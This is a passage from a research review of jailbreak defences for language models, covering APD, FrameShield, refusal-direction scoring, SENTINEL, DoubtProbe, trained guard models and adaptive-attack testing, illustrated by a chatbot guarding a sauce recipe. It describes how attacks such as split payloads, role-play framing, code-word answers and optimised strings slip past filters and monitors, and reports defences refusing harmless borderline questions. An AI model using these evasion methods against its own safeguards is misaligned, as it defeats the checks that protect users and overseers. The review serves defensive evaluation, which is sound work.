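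Fang and Fang do not name the protected model or the judge of harmful outputs, so the 87.4% cannot be compared with other studies' attack success rates. They list the effect on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, among their metrics but report no values for it, so it is unclear whether prompts still make sense after APD edits them.

Removing parts of the system gave these results:

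| Version of APD | Detection accuracy | FPR | Reduction in harmful outputs | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.3% | 3.8% | 87.4% | 12.3 ms |
| Without the VAE | 82.7% | 6.0% | 74.1% | 12.1 ms |
| Without the graph features | 85.3% | 5.5% | 78.6% | 11.5 ms |
| Larger classifier, not distilled | 92.5% | 3.7% | 87.7% | 28.4 ms |

Both sources of information help the classifier, and distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) saves time with almost no loss of accuracy. But removing the VAE also removes the classifier's main description of what the prompt says. Showing that *separation* helps would require replacing the VAE with an ordinary compression of the same size. In another test, pushing harder for independence by raising *β* to 1 lowered accuracy to 89.7%, which suggests that separation doesn't help.

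A scatter plot in the paper shows the VAE's output for 50 adversarial prompts and 50 benign ones, which form two distinct clusters. This is evidence that APD can distinguish attacks from ordinary prompts. However, the plot would have to show two parts of the same prompt to support the claim that APD can separate the harmful part of an attack from the rest.

Even as a detector, APD may be less accurate on unfamiliar prompts. It was still 89.7% accurate on 1,000 new attacks that Fang and Fang wrote by paraphrasing and obfuscation. Related classifiers, trained on models' hidden states, did far worse in *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025). They scored above 98% on prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but caught at most 43% of the harmful prompts in two other datasets, and in one case none. The researchers then replaced the harmful words in familiar prompts with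 innocent ones, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged most of these, apparently because of the phrasing. Rewording the harmless questions brought accuracy back up to between 83% and 100%.

APD also has a theoretical upper bound on the classifier's error, equal to the error on the *m* = 14,700 training prompts plus √((ln|*H*| + ln(1/*δ*))/(2*m*)). |*H*| is the number of classifiers that training could produce, and *δ* is the chance that the bound fails. A standard network of the stated size has about a million adjustable numbers in its attention layers alone. Even if each could take only two values, the added term would be about 5, which would make the bound uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

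### Learning from matched pairs

Labels on parts of prompts can supply what APD's objective lacks. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) created pairs of prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, and pairs that share a framing but differ in goal. For the sandwich shop, one pair might ask for the sauce recipe, first through a play and then through an interview. Another might use the same play in both prompts, but ask for the recipe in one and the opening hours in the other. Training makes the goal components of the first pair more similar, and the framing components of the second.

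The separation is partial. On Llama-3-8B, the goal explained 37% of the variation in the goal component and 18% in the framing component. The framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing component and 18% in the goal component. Farzam and colleagues do not aim for complete independence because a coherent jailbreak needs a framing that suits its goal. For example, a retiring cook could plausibly explain a sauce but would be an odd source for the alarm code.

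The FrameShield detector flags prompts whose framing is unusual compared with about 1,200 harmless ones. The version that uses the best layer for each model was 74–94% accurate on eight models, compared with 59–75% for JBSHIELD. Because FrameShield ignores a prompt's goal, it can detect a familiar jailbreak framing around a new request, but it may also flag a harmless play framed like a jailbreak.

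### The refusal direction

Another way to give a component a meaning is to compare hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the hidden states at a given layer and token position over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

*r* = *μ*_harmful − *μ*_harmless

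The refusal direction *r̂* is this vector, *r*, scaled to length 1. A prompt with hidden state *h* gets the score *h* · *r̂*, which is high when the hidden state resembles those of requests the model refuses. Adding *r* to the hidden states made models refuse harmless instructions, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga, so the direction affects behaviour as well as reflecting it.

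A jailbreak can lower a prompt's score along this direction. Arditi and colleagues added one optimised string of characters to harmful instructions for a small Qwen model, and the instructions' scores fell almost to the level of harmless ones. A random string of the same length had little effect. A defence that scores a whole prompt this way can therefore miss jailbreaks.

The experiments also did not establish that the refusal direction represents refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent harm, danger or something with no simple description. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a separate direction for harmfulness. There may also be more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds distinct directions, although those for safety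 refusals are relatively similar. *Minionese* (2026) reviews research that found families of directions that can each produce refusal.

### SENTINEL: matching the prompt with the answer

SENTINEL uses the refusal direction but first tries to remove the text that disguises the harmful request. Chen and colleagues observe that the answer to a successful jailbreak is about the hidden request, whatever else the prompt contains, so SENTINEL looks for the parts of the prompt that agree with the answer as the model writes it.

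It divides the prompt and the unfinished answer into overlapping windows of 5, 10 and 15 tokens. For each window, it averages the hidden states from the model's last layer and scales the result to length 1. It then gives every prompt window a weight in *p* and every answer window a weight in *q*, with each set of weights adding up to 1, and minimises

*p*ᵀ*D*_xy*q* − *α*(*p*ᵀ*D*_xx*p* + *q*ᵀ*D*_yy*q*)

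*D*_xy contains the squared distances between prompt windows and answer windows, so the first term is low when the weight is on windows with similar meanings. *D*_xx and *D*_yy contain the distances within the prompt and within the answer. Subtracting these terms favours spreading the weight over varied windows, because otherwise it might all go to the closest pair.

Suppose the play has one window about the cook's retirement and two about the sauce, and the answer has two windows that begin the recipe. Each sauce window is at a squared distance of 0.4 from one answer window and 0.5 from the other. The two sauce windows are 0.6 apart, as are the two answer windows, and the retirement window is 1.6 from everything in the answer. With *α* = 0.25, the value that Chen and colleagues use, three possible choices give:

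| Where the weight goes | Distance between prompt and answer | Variety | Objective (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement and one answer window | 1.60 | 0 | 1.60 |
| One sauce window and the closest answer window | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Both sauce windows and both answer windows, equally | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The last choice wins, so SENTINEL keeps the text about the sauce and drops the retirement.

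The first term penalises spreading the weight. The variety terms cancel half of that penalty at *α* = 0.25 and all of it at 0.5. Above 0.5, the objective rewards spreading. This fits the experiments, in which values above 0.25 brought in irrelevant text and increased both successful attacks and false positives.

SENTINEL next gives each token the average weight of the windows that contain it. It then uses five cut-offs to produce several shortened versions of the combined prompt and answer, and keeps two that differ. It runs both through the model and averages their scores along the refusal direction. If the average is more than two standard deviations above the mean for harmless text, SENTINEL stops the answer with a refusal. About 2.5% of harmless prompts should exceed this threshold.

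The check runs every 10 tokens, up to ten times, so it covers only the first 100 tokens of an answer. The recipe in the play comes in the second scene, which could easily start later. More checks would cover later text but take more time. On AutoDAN prompts, which average almost 1,500 tokens, one check takes about 0.4 seconds, so ten would add about four seconds to an answer that SENTINEL never stops.

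### SENTINEL's results

Chen and colleagues used 300 test cases per attack from HarmBench, a standard set of jailbreak tests, and its own classifier as the judge. They also sent 2,000 borderline questions from OR-Bench, which are harmless but sound risky, and had GPT-4 identify the refusals. Each cell gives the rate without and then with SENTINEL:

| Model | ASR: GCG | ASR: PAIR | ASR: mixed intents | ASR: fragmented payload | Borderline questions refused |
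|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 44.0% → 5.7% | 26.0% → 2.3% | 19.7% → 1.3% | 12.3% → 2.0% | 15.8% → 34.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 44.7% → 0.7% | 18.3% → 1.7% | 16.0% → 0.7% | 14.7% → 4.7% | 7.4% → 29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.0% → 4.0% | 67.0% → 2.0% | 68.3% → 3.0% | 16.7% → 3.3% | 1.7% → 24.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81.7% → 6.0% | 67.3% → 7.3% | 57.7% → 1.0% | 14.3% → 5.0% | 5.3% → 20.8% |

The mixed-intent attack, RADICAL, blends a harmful request with harmless ones, like the customer who asks about a birthday lunch and also requests the recipe. SENTINEL stopped nearly all of these attacks. The fragmented attack, DSA, hides the request by splitting it into a puzzle that the model must reassemble. SENTINEL has an advantage here because a fluent answer reveals what the fragments spell out. This test is not very demanding, though, since these models often failed to solve the puzzle and DSA rarely worked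 even without a defence.

SENTINEL refused only 1.6–3.1% of ordinary harmless prompts, so repeating the check does not seem to add many false alarms. But it refused between a fifth and a third of borderline questions, and a business that gets many odd but innocent questions would still turn away a lot of customers. Most rival defences refused more of these questions. On Mistral, Circuit Breaker, which retrains the model to disrupt harmful answers, refused 67.9%.

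The matching works less well when the answer strays from the request. Chen and colleagues measured how reliably the token scores picked out the words of the original request, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The result was close to 1 for GCG and AutoDAN, but about 0.75 for GPTFuzz on Vicuna, where the model's answers tended to elaborate on the role-play and neglect the request inside it. The ASR stayed below 7% in tests where attackers optimised against the matching step.

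### What the answer adds

A defence can check the chatbot's answer as well as the prompt, because even when the prompt hides the request, a useful answer has to contain the forbidden information in some form. If the chatbot playing the late grandmother begins listing ingredients, the defence can assess that list instead of inferring from the prompt what the customer wanted.

A defence can also check the model's hidden states during the answer, where a harmfulness signal suppressed at the prompt may return. *HARC* compares hidden states at the prompt with an average over the first 32 tokens of the answer, in two open models. PAIR suppressed the harmfulness signal at the prompt, but the signal returned strongly while the model was writing the harmful answer. It returned only moderately for requests disguised as computer code. The hidden states evidently contain some information about the harm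 in the answer, but it appears too late for the model to stop by itself. A monitor can use that signal to stop the answer.

Reading only the answer also has a weakness, because an attacker can ask for the answer in code words. If a customer tells the chatbot to call vinegar "rain" and mustard "sunlight", the recipe may look like a poem about the weather to anyone who hasn't seen that instruction. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found attacks of this kind against an earlier Anthropic system that screened prompts and answers separately. They replaced it with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt.

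Paid testers then looked for jailbreaks that could get answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. They found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, a rate about half as high. Chance could explain the difference, because at the old rate testers would find about four in 226,000 queries on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The only jailbreak that got every question answered on the new system took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four on the old system. The joint classifier needed about 50% more computing power to run, though later versions in the same study needed far less.

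None of this helps when the answer is also harmless. If the patient customer asks only whether the sauce contains celery, the prompt and the answer match, and both are about an allergy.

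## Rebuilding a request from its parts

A jailbreak can scatter its payload through a single prompt and have the model reassemble it. Suppose a customer sends a sandwich shop's chatbot a long catering form. The words of a request for the house sauce recipe are in different fields, among addresses and delivery times, and a note at the end asks the chatbot to join those fields and answer the resulting request.

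A guard model that judges each part separately finds only a harmless note and words like "sauce" and "recipe", which also appear in genuine catering orders, so the act-on-any rule isn't triggered. The chatbot reads the whole form and follows the note, so the forbidden request may not appear whole until the chatbot is answering it.

*DrAttack* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that splitting a request into parts within one prompt could jailbreak the leading models of the time. Similar attacks later got past the prompt filter in Anthropic's older safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often became detectable once the model began to answer, because it reassembled the pieces into something like the ciphers that the filter had learned to block.

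Splitting up a request can make the answer less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split the request and disguised the answer, using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. They found this only slightly reassuring, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

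### Summarise, rebuild, compare

DoubtProbe, the defence that Yin and colleagues designed, looks for scattered requests without using the answer. It condenses the prompt *Q* into a structured outline *S*, rebuilds the prompt from the outline alone, and checks whether the rebuilt version *Q̂* has lost anything important:

*Q* → *S* → *Q̂*

A language model performs four tasks, each with its own instructions:

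1. The Structurer writes the outline. It records the type of task, the user's apparent goal, and a short preview of each block of text, code, data or constraints. It also notes any instruction to build something from pieces. It must not judge whether the request is harmful or guess at hidden motives. For the catering form, it might record "complete a catering order", a large block of data that starts with an address, and a note about combining fields.
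2. The Reconstructor receives only the outline and rewrites the request from it, without softening anything or inventing missing details. It might write, "Help me with a catering form that has several fields, and follow the note about combining them."
3. The Comparator receives the original prompt, the outline and the rebuilt prompt. It ignores safety and blocks the prompt if the rebuilding has dropped or weakened important content. The rebuilt catering form no longer contains the words in the fields, so the Comparator blocks it.
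4. The Semantic Auditor judges whether the original prompt asks for help with something harmful. It might mistake the form for an ordinary order and pass it.

DoubtProbe refuses a prompt if either the Comparator or the Auditor flags it, so the customer doesn't get the recipe, even though none of the four steps detects that the customer wanted it. If SAID's extraction misses a request, the request goes through to the protected model. DoubtProbe can still block a prompt when its Structurer misses the request, because it treats the omission as evidence of deception.

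This works only if the rebuilt prompt leaves out something from the original. The scattered message about ingredients, quantities and mixing consists of plain questions, which the outline can list and the rebuilt prompt can repeat. The Comparator would then find nothing wrong, and only the Auditor could stop the message, by reading the questions together and inferring their purpose. The rebuilt prompt would probably also keep the play about the retiring cook, with the cook still explaining the sauce.

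In the paper's main text, the Auditor receives only the original prompt, but in the appendix it also receives the rebuilt one and must block the prompt if the rebuilding has hidden or softened a harmful goal. The appendix version has to wait for the Reconstructor, so it cannot run fully in parallel with the structural check.

### A proof about missing information

Yin and colleagues support the design with a proposition about omissions. Let *f* be the step that produces the outline, *S* = *f*(*Q*), and let *g* be the step that rebuilds the prompt, *Q̂* = *g*(*S*). Let *φ* be some attribute of a prompt, such as what its joined fields ask for. Suppose that two prompts have the same outline but differ in this attribute:

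*f*(*Q*₁) = *f*(*Q*₂), but *φ*(*Q*₁) ≠ *φ*(*Q*₂)

The proposition is that no method of rebuilding prompts from the outline alone can guarantee to preserve *φ* for both.

To prove it, note that *g* receives the same input in both cases. If *g* involves no randomness, it returns the same *Q̂* both times, and *φ*(*Q̂*) can match at most one of the originals. If *g* is random, as language models often are, both prompts still lead to the same distribution of rebuilt prompts. A single rebuilt prompt cannot match both originals, so

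Pr[*φ*(*Q̂*) = *φ*(*Q*₁)] + Pr[*φ*(*Q̂*) = *φ*(*Q*₂)] ≤ 1

For at least one of the two prompts, the rebuilding must therefore lose the attribute at least half the time.

Suppose the joined fields of a second catering form make a request for extra napkins. If the outline of each form mentions only "a note about combining fields", the Reconstructor cannot determine which form had the napkins and which had the sauce.

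The proof applies equally to harmless attributes, such as a delivery time or the number of sandwiches, although Yin and colleagues describe *φ* as an attribute relevant to harmful behaviour. The napkin form loses as much information as the sauce form, and the Comparator, which doesn't assess safety, has the same grounds for blocking both. The proposition also doesn't establish that jailbreaks lose more information than ordinary prompts, or that the Comparator will detect the loss.

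DoubtProbe's design probably loses some of the prompt's content. The instructions call for "lossless" extraction, but the outline has room for only a preview and a rough size for each block, so a long, harmless contract or program won't fit. Only experiments can show how often DoubtProbe blocks harmless prompts as a result.

### DoubtProbe's results and how they are averaged

In the main tests, Qwen2.5-72B was both the protected model and the model that ran the defence. GPT-4o judged whether attacks had succeeded, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether the system had refused harmless requests.

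| Test | No defence | DoubtProbe |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on JBB, a mixture of well-known jailbreaks | 29.3% | 10.0% |
| ASR on CodeAttack, requests hidden in programming tasks | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Average ASR over nine attack sets | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| FPR on AlpacaEval, ordinary instructions | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| FPR on OR-Bench, harmless requests that look suspicious | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The attack prompts were fixed in advance, and attackers who adapted to the defence did better.

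The average ASR gives each of the nine attack sets equal weight, so 82 PAIR prompts count as much as CodeAttack's 2,600. The JBB figure seems instead to pool 1,072 prompts, including 390 DAN prompts from another collection. Pooling them reproduces the undefended 29.3% and gives 9.4% with the defence, close to the published 10.0%. DAN accounts for about 97 of the roughly 101 attacks that still succeeded and PAIR for the other four, so the JBB result mostly measures how well DoubtProbe handles one kind of role-play.

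CodeAttack is the most relevant test of scattered requests, but its reported attack success rate of 15.2% without a defence looks too low. The rates for its four disguised categories are 0%, 13.5%, 96.9% and 10.0%, and the categories are equally large, so the overall rate should be 30.1%. DoubtProbe's reported overall rate matches the average of its four categories, but the overall rates for most rival defences are about half their category averages. The published comparison therefore probably understates DoubtProbe's advantage on this test.

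Nearly all of that advantage comes from the category with the 96.9% ASR, in which the model has to assemble the request from ordered pieces. DoubtProbe reduced that rate to 0.2%. This is strong evidence that the method works on this format of scattered request, but much weaker evidence that it works on others.

Yin and colleagues repeated the tests with Llama-3.1-70B instead of Qwen. The ASR on CodeAttack fell from 64.6% to 0.4%, but the FPR on AlpacaEval was 6.8%, about three times as high as with Qwen. Long forms, contracts and programs are the harmless prompts most likely to lose details in an outline, but neither FPR benchmark was designed around them. A business that receives many of them could have a considerably higher FPR.

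### What each branch contributes

Removing parts of DoubtProbe shows which attacks each part stops:

| Version | Average ASR | DAN | PAIR | CodeAttack | Average FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.3% | 24.9% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Structural check only | 10.8% | 42.3% | 34.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Auditor only | 6.0% | 32.6% | 4.9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| Comparator also judges harm, no separate Auditor | 4.8% | 32.1% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 2.3% |

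The structural check is almost enough on its own to stop CodeAttack but has little effect on DAN, which succeeded 42.8% of the time without any defence. The Auditor is much better at stopping PAIR, whose prompts are usually fluent prose. Giving both jobs to the Comparator works nearly as well as the complete system against CodeAttack and PAIR, but not against DAN.

The complete system does better on DAN than the separate results of its two branches can explain. Alone, the structural check lowers the ASR by 0.5 percentage points and the Auditor lowers it by 10.2. Even if they stopped entirely different prompts, blocking every prompt that either one flags would leave an ASR of 32.1%, but the complete system's ASR is 24.9%. The appendix's version of the Auditor might account for the difference, since the rebuilt prompt would give it evidence it lacks when working alone. Random variation between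 runs could also contribute.

One published example of a prompt that gets through is a PAIR prompt asking for a thriller scene that includes details of an illegal act. The rebuilt prompt preserves the request, so the Comparator does not flag it, and the Auditor treats the fiction as a borderline case. Another example, from the DAN set, asks how to target undecided voters with AI-generated political messages. The request is undisguised, and the Auditor passes it because it finds no clearly forbidden purpose. Some of the remaining DAN "successes" may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful.

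To show the value of the structural check, Yin and colleagues describe a CodeAttack prompt that the Auditor allows when working alone, but the detailed record of the same case lists the prompt as blocked. The averages in the table are better evidence that the check helps.

DoubtProbe increased response time by 5.0% on average in a small test of five harmless and five harmful prompts, each run three times with no other traffic. The increase is small because the checks run while the protected model writes its answer, as in SelfDefend. The checks still require more computing power, because every prompt needs four extra calls to a large model.

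### Training guard models on split requests

A developer can instead train a guard model on examples of split requests to recognise them in a single reading. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, did this for a family of IBM guard models. They had language models write plainly harmful prompts and then disguise them using 24 strategies, one at a time or in random groups of three. One strategy was payload splitting, which breaks a request into harmless-looking parts that a model can reassemble.

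The larger of their two models had an AUC of 0.871 on a combined set of harmful-content tests. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At a false positive rate of about 10%, the model flagged 68% of the harmful items. These figures cover many kinds of content, so they don't show how much the split examples helped.

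In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) report that an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard flagged 72% of 100 plain harmful prompts, but only 50% when a template cut them into pieces for the model to rejoin. A guard model that reads the whole prompt can therefore still miss a harmful request if it doesn't connect the pieces.

Yang and colleagues' own guard model is much smaller, with 137 million parameters, and keeps learning after its release. It compares the internal representation of each new prompt with those of its training prompts. If the new prompt is unusually far from both the safe and the unsafe ones, the system treats it as a possible new attack and trains on it. The model reached its best detection rate on the split format after two training steps, each with one example, while Llama Guard needed about four to six steps. When Yang and colleagues trained their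 model on ten kinds of attack in turn, it detected all 50 split prompts they had set aside for testing.

The model may have learned so quickly because it recognised the template instead of the request. All the training and test prompts for this attack were harmful and used the same template. Performance on ordinary prompts barely changed, but none of the harmless prompts in that test used the split format. After training on two sauce forms, such a guard model might block every catering form with a note about combining fields, including the harmless one about napkins. A fair test would include harmless requests in the same format and harmful requests in new formats.

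*AprielGuard* (2025), from ServiceNow's SLAM Lab, describes a newer guard model trained entirely on synthetic data, with attacks built from varied templates and rules. On ten benchmarks of adversarial prompts, it detected 92% of attacks with an FPR of 11%. Granite Guardian 3.3, a later version of IBM's model, detected 81% with an FPR of 12%. These results again cover attacks in general, so they don't show whether either model is good at detecting split requests.

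It is hard to tell whether trained guard models outperform DoubtProbe. Yin and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 blocked 83.4% of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval, which would make it useless as a filter. Yet in the *AprielGuard* evaluation, the same model wrongly flagged only 5% of the harmless prompts in safety benchmarks, many of which sound dangerous. The difference probably comes from how Yin and colleagues ran the model, so their comparison with Llama Guard deserves little weight.

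Training has also helped less when the pieces arrive as separate requests. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), Llama Guard 3 reached an AUC of 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks after training on examples of them, but only 0.76 on decomposed requests after equivalent training. The training examples came from the same generator as the test prompts, which should have made both tasks easier than detecting an unfamiliar attack.

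## How well the defences have been tested

Most results so far come from fixed attacks, meaning prompts that researchers collected or generated without the defence in place. These tests measure how a defence handles old attacks, but are poor evidence of how it would handle an attacker who knows the defence and writes new prompts to beat it.

Suppose a sandwich shop has 200 old prompts that once got its chatbot to reveal the house sauce recipe. It installs a defence that extracts the customer's request, and only 10 of the prompts still work. People wrote those prompts to fool the chatbot, before the extractor existed. A customer who knows about the extractor will look for a prompt that fools both, perhaps by trying one play after another, and needs only one to work. The attack success rate of 5% on the old prompts does not predict how long that search will take.

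Yin and colleagues define the attacker's goal against DoubtProbe as

sup_*Q* Pr[the defence passes *Q* and the answer is harmful]

where "sup" means the highest value that any prompt *Q* can reach. A fixed test instead averages this probability over a list of prompts. The highest value can be close to 100% even when the average is close to zero.

### What a sound adaptive test requires

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that jailbreak research has neglected a lesson from earlier work on image classifiers, where variants of known attacks regularly broke published defences. They want defences tested against attackers who know the design, adapt to it and have ample resources.

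An attacker with full knowledge knows every step of the pipeline, including the instructions to each model. Testing against such an attacker shows whether a defence depends on its design staying secret. Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, a defence that runs a model twice under different instructions and compares its actions. Their automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% with full knowledge.

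The attack must also target the whole pipeline, because a prompt succeeds only if it gets past the extractor and the protected model then complies. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker should look for prompts that succeed across many of those choices.

The number of attempts matters because a weak search can make a weak defence look strong. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success, and an attacker who learns from failures should do better. GCG's standard settings use 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in total, to find one short string. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is not secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can beat it in a day. They also recommend testing with human attackers. In a selected set of their scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while participants in a contest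 with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Finally, testers must check that the answers are harmful. A search guided by an automatic judge can find prompts whose answers the judge wrongly counts as harmful, even though the defence worked. For example, the shop's chatbot might invent a plausible sauce recipe, and a judge without access to the real one could count it as a leak. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

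An adaptive ASR lower than the ASR for fixed prompts is also a sign of a weak adaptive test. An adaptive attacker can always reuse the fixed prompts, so the best adaptive attack should do at least as well against the same defence, model and requests. If the adaptive ASR is lower, the likely reasons are chance, a difference in set-up or a poor search for attacks.

Passing a good test does not prove that a defence is secure, because a better attacker may still break it. Erase-and-check has a provable guarantee, but only against attacks that leave the harmful request intact and add a limited number of tokens.

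### Twelve defences that failed

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their own ASRs were above 90% for most of them. None of the 12 is a decomposition defence, but several have similar components:

| Defence | Similar component in a decomposition defence | ASR under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| RPO, which adds optimised safety text to the prompt | RePD's added instruction | 98% |
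| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's task after untrusted text | CCFC's repetition of the core question | Above 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, which classify text as safe or unsafe | The guard models that judge segments | Above 90% |
| PIGuard, another classifier | The same guard models | 71% |
| MELON, which compares two runs of a model | DoubtProbe's comparison of two prompts | 95% |

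Only the RPO result concerns jailbreaks. The other defences in the table address prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or message that the model reads on a user's behalf. A prompt injection attacker has to redirect the model's actions, so the percentages do not transfer directly to jailbreaks. The similarities are also partial; CCFC, for instance, checks two answers for harm as well as repeating the question.

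The classifier results are still a warning for defences that judge segments. Many of the successful injections did not look harmful, and Nasr and colleagues conclude that the classifiers could not flag them, especially out of context, without many more false positives. A guard model that receives one segment at a time has even less context. Nasr and colleagues do think such classifiers are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

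Chen and colleagues also tested RPO and Circuit Breakers, another of the 12, for comparison with SENTINEL. The highest ASR of any standard attack was 20.7% against RPO and 16.3% against Circuit Breakers. Nasr and colleagues reached 98% and 100% respectively. The two studies can be roughly compared because both took harmful requests from HarmBench. The protected models may have differed, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

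### RePD and the random instruction

Wang and colleagues recognised that an attacker who knows how RePD works could tune a prompt to its fixed instruction, so they added a step that randomly replaces words in the instruction with similar ones each time. In the preprint's adaptive test on Vicuna-7B, the ASR was 76% with the fixed instruction and 6% with the randomised one. On the other five models, the ASR was 42–73% with the fixed instruction and 2–11% with the randomised one.

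The 6% is suspiciously low, because RePD's ASR on the same model was 26% in the main comparison, which mixed automated attacks with encodings and ready-made templates. With the random instruction, the supposedly stronger attackers succeeded less often than that mixture on five of the six models and equally often on the sixth. Against the rival defences on Vicuna-7B, they succeeded more often than the mixture, as stronger attackers should. For example, the ASR against GPT paraphrasing rose from 41% to 85%.

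Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. A likely reason is that the attacks were too closely tuned to one wording. The appendix lists mostly default settings for GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, and does not mention trying each candidate prompt against several versions of the instruction. A gibberish string that works with one version may fail when a few words change. If so, the 6% mainly measures how badly such strings transfer between versions. The two experiments may also have used different mixtures of attacks, or the main comparison may have used the fixed instruction.

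An attacker who expects the wording to change can choose prompts that work with many versions. Swapping in synonyms doesn't change the meaning of RePD's instruction, so it probably does little against a well-written play that misleads the chatbot about what the customer is asking. The true ASR on Vicuna-7B for attackers who use these methods could be anywhere from 6% to 76%.

### SENTINEL against an attacker with full access

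Chen and colleagues gave their attacker complete access to Vicuna-7B, the protected model. The attacker could adjust the numbers that represent text at 20 extra positions at the end of the prompt, even to values that match no real word. Someone typing into a chatbot has less freedom than this.

The search was designed to make the model begin its answer by agreeing, and to make SENTINEL rank irrelevant words above the words of the harmful request. In a second version, the opening of the answer also had to name the harmful topic.

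| Attack | ASR without adaptation | Adaptive, agreeable opening only | Adaptive, opening also names the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 6.0% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| AutoDAN | 2.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| GPTFuzz | 4.3% | 3.7% | 4.7% |

The first version disrupted SENTINEL's matching. The score for ranking the request's words fell to between 0.14 and 0.32, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The answers often wandered off the subject or turned into gibberish, though. When the opening had to name the topic, the answers stayed on the subject, but the score rose to at least 0.95 because the answer revealed the request. This is the best experimental support for SENTINEL's premise that a useful answer exposes the attacker.

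However, the attacker did not try to manipulate the last step of the pipeline, in which SENTINEL scores the selected text along the refusal direction and makes its decision from that score. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that an optimised string can lower this score for a whole prompt. The test also did not include attackers who delay the harmful part of the answer until after SENTINEL's last check.

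The printed formula for the defence in this test gives the variety terms four times their usual weight in SENTINEL. If the experiment followed that formula, the attacker was optimising against a different version of the defence.

Three of the six adaptive results are lower than their non-adaptive counterparts. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but full access evidently helped this attacker very little. Either SENTINEL is hard to beat or the search was poor, and we cannot tell which from this experiment.

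### DoubtProbe against attackers who see its decisions

Yin and colleagues ran three automated attackers against the complete DoubtProbe system on Qwen2.5-72B, with 100 harmful goals. The attackers could submit prompts and see the final outcome, but not the outline, the rebuilt prompt or the reasons for a block.

| Attacker | Search settings | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-GA | 8 candidates in each of 100 rounds | 22% |
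| PAIR | 20 parallel searches of 5 rounds | 10% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | Up to 1,000 queries | 4% |

These results are more believable than RePD's because the attackers succeeded more often than fixed prompts, as expected. PAIR's ASR was about twice the 4.9% its ready-made prompts achieved, and AutoDAN-GA's 22% was almost seven times the 3.3% average for all the fixed attacks. With only 100 goals, the 22% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Yin and colleagues did not run the attackers on the undefended model, so it is unclear how many attacks DoubtProbe stopped.

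PAIR's result also depends on the definition of success. PAIR normally counts an attack as successful only if a judge scores the answer 10 out of 10. No answer scored 10, so the usual rule would have given an ASR of zero. After reading examples, Yin and colleagues decided that answers scoring 9 contained harmful content, so they lowered the threshold. A sound test needs this kind of manual check, which in this case made the defence look worse.

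All three adaptive attackers are general tools, and Yin and colleagues do not describe an attack designed around DoubtProbe's outline or its comparison of the two prompts. Ready-made DAN prompts, which use role-play, had an ASR of 24.9% in the main tests, higher than the ASR of any adaptive attacker. The two sets of tests used different questions, so this does not prove that the adaptive attackers missed stronger prompts, but a customer who knew how DoubtProbe worked would probably start with fluent role-play.

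### Adaptive results for the other defences

EDDF, SelfDefend and Intent-FT were also tested against attackers who searched for jailbreaks with the defence in place. The results range from no successful attacks on EDDF to an attack success rate (ASR) of 49% against Intent-FT in the worst case. These results can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers, budgets and judges all differed. Intent-FT's higher ASR may be due as much to a stronger attack as to a weaker defence.

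### Defences without an adaptive attacker

Shavit acknowledges that RLM-JB has not been tested against a fully adaptive attacker. Besides the AutoDAN-style prompts, Shavit tested newer attacks from a public catalogue and common variations on them. Shavit reports that RLM-JB detected them all without a false positive, but does not state how many there were. These attacks can test whether a detector catches recent techniques, but their inventors were not trying to beat RLM-JB.

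The broadest test of this kind is in *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026). Its defence inserts punctuation marks before, after or around words at chosen positions instead of taking the prompt apart, on the theory that jailbreaks depend on exact wording more than ordinary questions do. The play about the retiring cook would reach the chatbot with a few stray brackets and exclamation marks in it.

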